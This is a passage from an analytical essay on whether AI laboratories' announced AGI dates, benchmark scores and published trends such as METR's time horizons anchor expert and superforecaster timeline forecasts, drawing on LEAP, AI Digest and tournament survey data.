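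Altman's wording makes these dates targets, but people can easily read them as timelines. A reporter for The Information called them a "very specific prediction". (In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have met the first goal, by its own measurements.)

The livestream would make a poor event study. On the same day, according to Harvey, OpenAI completed a legal restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, and Altman mentioned $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. If forecasters chose earlier dates that week, they might have been responding to the funding and spending news.

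### Greenblatt's reply to Anthropic

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined Anthropic's date in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He first tried to make the prediction precise enough to test. He inferred that powerful AI could do nearly all AI research and development without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Since Anthropic had given no probability, he assumed it meant about 50%.

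Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 for an answer, so he worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, where AI reaches a comparable level in September 2027. In his judgment, real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI, but Anthropic's date left only 17, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time. This gave the following schedule:

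| Date | What should happen if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
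| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully or almost fully automates AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His median forecast for December 2026 resembled the schedule's entry for March 2026. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, which pointed to 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. AI that could complete tasks of that length would still be far from automating all the engineering at an AI company.

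Greenblatt considered the objection that AI will soon push progress above the trend by speeding up its own development. He thought this effect would probably be small until AI is much more capable. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on other things. A sudden breakthrough could also push progress above the trend, but he thought breakthroughs of that size happen about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the objection that AI had been doing this kind of work for only about 18 months, a short period to extrapolate from.

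AI has since advanced faster than the trend he used. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was more than seven months ahead of the trend and gave forecasters a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, even if they had never heard of Anthropic's prediction.

We can put a rough upper limit on how much the prediction influenced Greenblatt. In a footnote, he said his 6% already gave some weight to people with very short timelines, including Anthropic. He didn't say what probability he would have chosen otherwise. Even if it was zero, reaching 6% would mean giving Anthropic's 50% a weight of only 0.12. This assumes that he averaged the probabilities and interpreted Anthropic's prediction correctly. If Anthropic meant 25%, the limit is 0.24. He is also just one researcher,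 and someone who found the date convincing would have had less reason to write a rebuttal.

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how new evidence would change his forecast. If AI met the milestones for June 2026, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% and put his median at the start of 2031. Survey organisers could ask experts to do the same. If the events an expert had specified took place and she then changed her forecast as planned, she would probably be learning from those events. If she made an equally large change without them, researchers would need to look for another cause, such as a laboratory's announcement.

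He thought most of his arguments also applied to OpenAI's 2028 date, but he couldn't tell to what extent OpenAI meant that date as a prediction. Pachocki had said that the dates might be quite wrong and that OpenAI planned around them. Outsiders therefore have to guess how likely OpenAI thinks it is to meet them.

### Asking the same experts twice

Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. But we can't learn from a panel alone why its members changed their minds.

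In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted 352 machine learning researchers who had answered Katja Grace's 2016 survey, and were able to compare the forecasts of 49 of them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In 2016, these 49 researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062. Three years later, the date was 2076. The change was not statistically significant, because the sample was small and the researchers' views differed widely.

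Part of the 14-year change could have happened without anyone changing their answer. The survey asked in terms of years from the present, so the forecast of someone who answered "46 years" both times would have moved from 2062 to 2065. Sarma and colleagues mention that older AI forecasts similarly tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2019. These researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the full 2016 sample's 2058, although the definition was slightly different. But they expected a machine to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues think advances in language models may explain this. If so, researchers responded strongly to progress in one area but hardly changed their forecasts for human-level AI.

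These surveys show that a response to a laboratory's date would be hard to detect in a small panel, where even a 14-year change could be due to chance. They came years before the announcements of 2025, so they don't show how experts respond to such a date.

The LEAP panel is larger, and OpenAI's livestream took place between two of its surveys. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters.

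OpenAI's goals may have contributed to this, but so may the new models, test results and investments of the same nine months. The effect of Anthropic's date is even harder to study because the date was published before the first survey. Any panelists it influenced may have already taken it into account in their first answers, and comparing the surveys would then not reveal its effect.

The question is also a poor way to detect whether panelists respond to a published date. A panelist who moved her AGI forecast from 2038 to 2029 might expect AI to be only slightly more important in 2040, because AGI would exist by then under either forecast.

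The public's average rose by only 0.07. The public had probably heard less than experts about OpenAI's goals, but also less about everything else in AI, so the larger increase among experts doesn't show that the goals in particular caused it.

The superforecasters moved closer to the experts, narrowing the gap from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They may have learned from the experts' forecasts, which the institute published in November 2025. They may also have responded to the same news as the experts but had further to move because they started lower. Individual panelists often moved in opposite directions. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If OpenAI's goals had a strong effect on everyone, we would expect fewer large decreases.

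A different LEAP survey, which began on 20 November 2025, about three weeks after the livestream, suggests that the median expert gave OpenAI's date little weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the survey's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems of a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Someone who expected an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would surely have predicted a higher score for 2030.

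The experts were much too pessimistic. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so forecasts closer to the company's view would have been more accurate on this question. But the panel hadn't answered it before the livestream, so we don't know whether the announcement had a small effect or none.

### Why the gap between 2028 and 2050 doesn't measure credibility

LEAP's conditional medians for AGI are 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, about two decades later than the laboratories' dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier LEAP surveys that most of the panel rejects lab leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. Their conclusion seems right, but we can't calculate the laboratories' credibility from the gap.

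The forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. On that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100 lowers those figures to 20% and 60% and moves the median arrival date to the late 2050s.

Different definitions make the gap look larger. OpenAI's target is for a system that does one kind of work, and Greenblatt points out that a company could keep Anthropic's "powerful AI" to itself. LEAP's much broader definition requires an affordable product that most panelists accept as AGI.

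An expert could therefore believe OpenAI's target completely and still give LEAP a much later date. She might allow five years after 2028 for AI to master the other occupations, three for it to become a cheap enough product and two for panelists to agree, which would make her forecast 2038. If she would have said 2050 without OpenAI's target, the credibility equation gives λ as 12/22, or 0.55, although the true value is 1 because she believes the target completely.

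Such allowances would have to add up to 22 years to get from 2028 to 2050, which seems too much. Most LEAP experts probably doubt the laboratories' dates, but we can't tell how much from a forecast of 2050 alone. An expert could have reached it by giving those dates some weight and moving from 2060, or could have expected 2050 all along and given them no weight.

Different definitions can make a later deadline seem less likely than an earlier one. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey's definition was more demanding, since it required cheap AI to replace human labour fully or to transform the world just as profoundly. About 30 superforecasters answered the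 first question and 78 the second, so the difference may partly reflect who answered. Experts' forecasts also fell, from 45.5% by 2050 to 25% by 2070.

A survey could avoid the problem by using OpenAI's own wording to ask experts when the company will build an automated AI researcher. It would also have to specify who decides whether the system qualifies.

### Biological Anchors and *AI 2027*

A published model is more useful to forecasters than a company's date because they can examine its assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then estimates when someone could afford that much computation. Cotra's median date was 2050 when she published the model in 2020, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

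Forecasters can use Cotra's model without accepting her date. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament superforecasters' estimates into the model but kept her estimate of the computation required. According to Hadshar, this lowered the chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

The superforecasters don't seem to have relied on the model for their own forecasts. With their estimates as inputs, it produced about a 35% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2070. But in the survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI only a 3.8% chance by that year. The survey question used a demanding definition of transformative AI, growth of more than 15% in the world economy within a year, and affordable computation doesn't guarantee it. Even so, we would expect a higher figure if the model had strongly influenced their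 thinking about transformative AI.

Some participants recommended following other forecasters. One team wrote that the forecasts of Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community were among the stronger arguments for early dates. It suggested that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question closely. This is a reason to learn from those forecasts, but it doesn't show how much anyone on the team changed their own.

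In a 2023 survey, Clarke and McCaffary asked readers of two online forums whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own judgment. Anyone on the forums could take part, so the result may not apply to AI experts in general, but it suggests that one person's forecast can influence a large part of a community.

*AI 2027* told a story in which events came earlier than its authors' median dates, and they have since revised the model behind their forecasts. A story can be set in the most likely year and still be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. A reader who gave her forecast half weight but mistook 2027 for her median would end up a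 year and a half too early.

The scenario may also affect which milestones experts think about. Greenblatt used its sequence of events to test Anthropic's prediction, although he thought real progress was already about four months behind the scenario. Other experts may likewise adopt its milestones, such as superhuman coders, without adopting its dates. Comparing their forecasts from before and after the scenario came out wouldn't detect this.

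A detailed story can also make an early date easier to imagine, which would matter if anchors work by making people think of reasons that support them. An experimenter could test this by giving some experts the full story and others a short list of its dates, probabilities and arguments. If those who read the story forecast earlier dates, its vividness would probably be the cause.

### When forecasters rely on the same source

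Deference can lead forecasters to count the same evidence twice. The team that recommended deferring to Cotra also cited the forecast of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report. Karnofsky had drawn on several sources, including expert surveys and Cotra's model. A forecaster who treated his forecast and Cotra's as independent would count her model twice. The team also cited a survey of AI researchers, so the forecaster might count some experts twice too.

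A group's average forecast can get worse even if each member uses a published timeline sensibly. For example, five forecasters might have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 years, and then see a published timeline with an independent error of the same size. Each forecaster considers the timeline as reliable as her own estimate, so she averages the two, which reduces the standard deviation of her error from 10 years to 7.1.

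The five forecasts now look more consistent, because their spread falls from 10 years to 5. But the error of their average rises from

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{5}} \approx 4.5$$

years to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{10^2}{5} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 10^2} = \sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$$

years. When we average the five forecasts, their independent errors partly cancel out. The error in the published timeline does not, because all five forecasts contain half of it. Someone who saw only the forecasts would probably trust the average more than before, when she should trust it less.

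Adding forecasters wouldn't remove an error they all share. If LEAP's 339 experts had independent errors of typically 10 years, the error of their average would be about half a year. If they all gave half weight to the same timeline, and its error was also typically 10 years, the error of their average would be about five years. If that timeline was four years too early, it would make the average two years too early however many people took part.

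Treating the timeline as a sixth forecast, with a weight of one sixth, works best here and reduces the error of the average to 4.1 years. If the forecasters have already included it, we can undo the double counting as long as we know the weight they gave it. For example, if their average is 2036, the timeline is 2028 and they gave it a weight of one half, their original average was 2044. The best combined forecast is then (5 × 2044 + 2028)/6, or about 2041.

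Few people know exactly how much weight they gave to someone else's forecast. A survey could ask each expert for two dates, one based only on her own reasoning and one that also considers other people's views, but timelines she has already read may still influence the first.

Disagreement between forecasters gives a rough check on whether they rely on the same source. If the five forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, disagreement accounts for half of the total variation in their forecasts before they use the timeline and a third afterwards. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation across LEAP's questions, and experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for the other 49%. We would expect this split from independent forecasters, but it is only weak evidence of independence, because the questions cover many subjects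 besides AI timelines and overconfident experts would also produce a high share of disagreement.

Forecasters may also keep their views when they have good reason to reconsider them. The 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months and rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

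In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a structured debate between people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it. Their forecasts of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI had differed by about 20 percentage points, and the debate narrowed the gap by about one point. If both sides moved equally, each gave the other's forecast a weight of about 0.025, compared with 0.5 if each had considered the other as reliable as itself.

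These results make it unlikely that experts move their forecasts toward every number they see repeatedly. But the tournament's participants gave forecasts before discussing them, much as the workers in Aoki and colleagues' study answered before reading about job losses. The follow-up also brought together people who already disagreed strongly about the risk of catastrophe. A laboratory's announcement might more easily influence an expert who has never settled on a date for AGI.

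## Do benchmark scores and trends anchor forecasts?

Survey organisers often show the current best score next to a benchmark question, so we know at least one number that respondents could see. With AGI forecasts, we can only guess which laboratories' dates the forecaster has read. We can also check benchmark forecasts, because the questions tend to resolve within a year or two.

If the best model scores 40% today, a good forecaster predicts next year's score by adding the progress she expects to that 40%. She is anchored only if she adds too little. For example, if her evidence supports a gain of 30 points but she adds only 20, her forecast of 60% is 10 points too close to today's score.

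A published growth rate can instead pull forecasts toward the value it projects. If scores have been rising by two points a month, the trend line reaches 64% in a year. This could raise a forecast that would otherwise have been 55% and lower one that would have been 80%. A person who sees both the current score and the trend may respond to both, and her answer won't show how much each one influenced it.

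If reference values generally keep forecasts close to current scores, forecasts should tend to underestimate change. One year of results isn't enough to test this, because even unbiased forecasters would underestimate progress on most benchmarks in a year when it was surprisingly fast.

### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey asked people to predict five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, along with company revenue, public concern about AI and the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models. The organisers kept answers from 421 people.

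These forecasters were not a representative sample of AI experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, much earlier than most surveyed experts do.

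The table shows Epoch AI's results, with the reference values from the start of the survey. The last column is the change the median forecaster expected divided by the change that occurred, so a value below 1 means the forecast stayed too close to the reference value.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
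| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.)

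The forecasts were not consistently biased toward the values at the time. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters greatly overestimated the growth in public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.45%. The figure reached only about 0.6%.

Forecasts fell furthest short on Cybench, where the reference value was out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72%, and the miss would have been half as large. If they had multiplied by the same factor, they would have predicted 80%, which is nearly right. But we don't know whether they used either method. Epoch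 AI found other likely causes of the shortfall in the few dozen written explanations, such as respondents expecting laboratories to avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

The organisers also gave respondents numbers other than the current score. For OSWorld, they included the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved, and the median forecast was about three quarters of the way from the AI score to the human one. The human score may have pulled forecasts up while the AI score pulled them down. Some respondents seem to have ignored the numbers provided. The organisers gave estimated maximum scores for the RE-Bench tasks, which average about 1.8, yet some people predicted a higher result.

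### A new record during the survey

SWE-bench Verified is the best counterexample to the idea that current scores pull forecasts toward them. The median forecast was seven points too high, and anchoring on the current score can't cause an overshoot, though it could have reduced this one if people would otherwise have said 93%. Some respondents argued that laboratories work hard to do well on this benchmark. Others pointed out that the best reported score was already 72%, a figure that came out during the survey, and that scores usually climb quickly toward the ceiling once they start to rise. These respondents did use the current score, but as a sign of fast progress to come.

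*AI 2027* contained the same error. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 from a starting point of 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The two groups probably share many assumptions about AI progress, so this isn't a fully independent case.

The reference values changed during the survey. In late December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI found that some people with lower SWE-bench forecasts had reasoned from the old top score of 55%, probably because the organisers updated the numbers several weeks after the survey opened. Using 55% would have been a mistake in January, but it was reasonable in early December, when it was still the best score.

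Even the new SWE-bench score was open to dispute. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the score after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues say they did not count that result because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best single-attempt score rose only to 62% that month.

The organisers published separate results for people who answered before and after the o3 announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 scored forecasters in the earlier group and 275 in the later one. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was around 30% below the outcome and the later group's around 10% above it. These figures must be percentage points, since o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier group's median. The medians were therefore about 11% and 51%.

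The reference value rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40, which gives an anchoring index of 1.8. Anchoring alone shouldn't produce an index above 1, because when people adjust too little from a reference value, their forecasts move by less than the value does. The later group had also learned from o3 that scores could jump by more than 20 points within weeks of the benchmark's release.

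Epoch AI thinks the later group slightly overreacted. Some of the group's overestimate may come from the 24% reference value, which was based on OpenAI's own evaluation. In Epoch AI's tests, which determined the outcome, o3 scored at most 18.7%. If the later group had added the same 27 points to 18.7%, it would have predicted about 46%, only five points too high.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the printed number from that of the news, and different people answered before and after. Looking at respondents who answered after OpenAI's announcement but before the organisers updated the page would help, because they could have heard the news but would still have seen the old reference values. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. A future survey could avoid the problem by randomly showing people one of two true numbers, such as the best score with one attempt or with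 five, and explaining what each measures.

### An outdated revenue figure

The revenue question is better evidence that forecasters built their forecasts on a reference value. It asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The organisers printed figures that add up to $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

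Most of the $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By December, according to Epoch AI, the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 16/4.7, or 3.4-fold. If forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted

$$6.4 \times \frac{16}{4.7} \approx 21.8$$

billion dollars. That is $5.8 billion closer to the outcome, so the outdated number would explain about 40% of the $14.4 billion miss.

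Epoch AI made a similar calculation with threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents mentioned, and got $19.2 billion. By that calculation, the outdated baseline explains only 22% of the miss. This share is probably too low, because the calculation lowers the growth rate as well as correcting the baseline. Tripling the outdated $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, less than the $16 billion forecast. Either way, underestimating growth was the larger error, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

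Both calculations assume that people multiplied the printed baseline, and at least one of the best forecasters, Ajeya Cotra, thinks she did. Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. A year later, she reviewed her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and tried to reconstruct her reasoning. She first suspected that she had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, then concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor. Most of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts were vague about the numbers they had used.

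Forecasters could also have reached $16 billion without using the August figure. The organisers also printed OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 and pointed out that its annualised revenue would be higher than that by December. A forecaster might have taken $13 billion for OpenAI and tripled the $1.1 billion for the other two companies. If many people did this, OpenAI's projection influenced the survey more than the outdated baseline did.

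Respondents had little reason to doubt the organisers, so trusting a wrong number isn't necessarily a bias. However, the page gave the date of OpenAI's figure, so forecasters could have corrected the baseline with their own growth rate. At 3.4-fold growth a year, $3.6 billion in August would become $5.4 billion by December, close to the $5.5 billion that OpenAI reached. Those who didn't correct it may have anchored on the printed figure or missed the date.

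Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue and 70% of those for Cybench contained it, the two lowest shares among the questions Epoch AI checked. These were the questions with outdated reference values. Starting from an outdated value would make misses more common, but so would a year of unexpectedly fast growth.

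### The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts

The median forecast from LEAP's panel of recognised experts was that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, no model had solved more than one of 15 problems, or about 7%, when the panel answered. The median expert therefore expected the best result to rise from one solved problem to two.

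That is close to the present, as anchoring would predict, but it could also reflect a genuine expectation of slow progress. The reader pointed out that four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, or 20% of the set. By that measure, GPT-5.2's five solved problems were a smaller advance than they seemed. An experimenter could show some panelists "7%" and others "20% solved by at least one model" to test whether the choice of reference value affects their forecasts. It evidently doesn't determine everyone's answer, since a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

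LEAP's question about METR's time horizon shows how a published growth rate might influence experts. The panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, about 8.4 months before the deadline. METR had reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that horizons at 50% success were doubling about every seven months, and that the 80% horizon followed a similar trend at roughly a fifth of the length. At that rate, the year-end horizon would be

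$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

With a doubling time of 4.2 months, which was closer to recent progress, it would be 6 hours.

The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median matches the seven-month trend, but that doesn't prove they used the trend. Someone who believed in the faster trend could also have reached 3.4 hours by starting from the printed 1.5 and moving less than halfway to 6. Few experts may have actually answered 3.4, since the median could fall between a group that expected little change and another that expected a lot.

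The panel's answers to another question count against simple extrapolation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030 or earlier. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least two years. If the experts followed METR's trend for the first question, they seem not to have followed it for the second. They may have expected progress to slow, or the change from predicting a length to predicting a date may have affected their answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

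On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's summary gives one median for each group and doesn't compare answers from before and after that date. Anyone who knew the new score should have predicted at least 3.1 hours, so late answers well below that would suggest that people missed the news and relied on the 1.5 hours in the question. But people who answer just before a deadline may differ from those who answer early, so asking the early respondents again would be a better test.

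### Forecasters who used the trend

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she started with the best model's horizon at the time, about five hours, and extended the trend since 2019. That trend, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

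This is direct evidence that Cotra, a leading forecaster, started from a published trend. Her forecast fell between the slow trend and the fast one, in which horizons double every four months and would reach about 39 hours in a year. That looks like insufficient adjustment, but a forecaster who isn't sure which trend will continue should also choose a number between them. Her forecast soon looked too low. Within a month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

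Question writers can also draw attention to a trend. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, listed the doubling times that various answers would imply, such as seven months for 8 hours and 5.3 months for 12 hours. Forecasters gave the highest probability, 27%, to the range from 8 to 12 hours. Familiar growth rates could have drawn them to that range, but it was also near the middle of the list.

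Other questions ask for the growth rate itself. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* matches a question in AI Digest's survey for 2026, and traders gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below 4.5 months. That is much shorter than the seven months implied by the LEAP experts' median, but the two groups answered different questions and may have had different information. A survey could test whether the form of the question matters by randomly asking half of its experts for a horizon and half for a doubling time, then comparing the implied growth rates.

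### Earlier underestimates

Forecasters did much worse a few years earlier. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on several benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model by June 2022 to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that many considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far into the upper tail of their predictions.

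Accounts of the follow-up contest for 2023 differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters, whereas Sarma and colleagues say that machine learning researchers had improved by then and superforecasters had not. Steinhardt's own forecasts support the second account. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was at the 66th. He is only one researcher, but he had apparently learned from the first contest.

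The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted benchmark scores. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, sooner than participants had predicted.

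Anchoring on the low scores of the time would explain these errors, but so would sensibly extending a slow past trend just before progress sped up. Superforecasters might have relied on the scores more because they knew less about AI. But they also tend to give a lot of weight to how rarely dramatic changes have happened before, which could make them cautious whatever number they saw.

The AI Digest forecasters also saw current scores, but their forecasts for 2025 were much closer, so anchoring on reference values doesn't make large underestimates inevitable. These later forecasters also differed in other ways. They already expected very fast progress and had seen several years of it.

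### A model built on a benchmark trend

The AI Futures Project goes further than most forecasters by making METR's measure an explicit part of its model. The model predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone the group calls an Automated Coder. Forecasters enter the current doubling time of METR's horizon and the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates when AI will reach that horizon.

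AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why two of the group's forecasters changed their dates after publishing the model in December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon at 80% success from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

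We can estimate how much each change matters with a simpler model that keeps the doubling time constant. Suppose the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Reducing the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and brings the total to about 42 months. The faster doubling time therefore shortens the time by 18 months and the lower requirement by another six. The group's own model gives earlier dates, partly because it allows progress to accelerate, so these figures show only the relative size of the two effects. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's even though the update lists no change to his requirement, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered most.

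The new doubling time had several causes, only some of which were news about AI progress. New models had continued the fast trend since 2024. METR had also switched to a new version of its benchmark, which gave a faster trend than the old one, and the forecasters had reanalysed data they already had. Someone who saw only the revised dates might attribute the whole change to better models.

The update also mentions that some researchers at AI companies, whom the group respects, still expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did. The forecasters say they don't put much weight on this but that "it does count for something". They reason that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some people do expect one is some evidence for it. This reasoning treats the researchers' views as evidence and gives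 no sign of anchoring. But the forecasters don't say how many months those views moved their forecast, so readers can't check whether the weight was reasonable.

It is easy to see that a model like this relies on a published trend, but any errors in the trend carry over into its forecast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 80% horizon also fell by 20% and the doubling time stayed at four months, the Automated Coder would arrive only 1.3 months later. An error in the growth rate would matter more. If the true doubling time were 4.4 months instead of 4, the same calculation would put the milestone about four months later, and everyone who had extrapolated METR's trend would have forecast it too early for the same reason.

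## Do regulatory and safety thresholds shape forecasts?

Most thresholds in AI laws and laboratories' safety rules have no date, so they can't pull a forecast toward a particular year as directly as a laboratory's target can. They can still affect forecasts, and some of those effects are reasonable.

### The thresholds and how they could matter

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, regulators presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Developers of models above this threshold can contest the presumption, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, and the European Commission can add models below it to the category.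 The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes.

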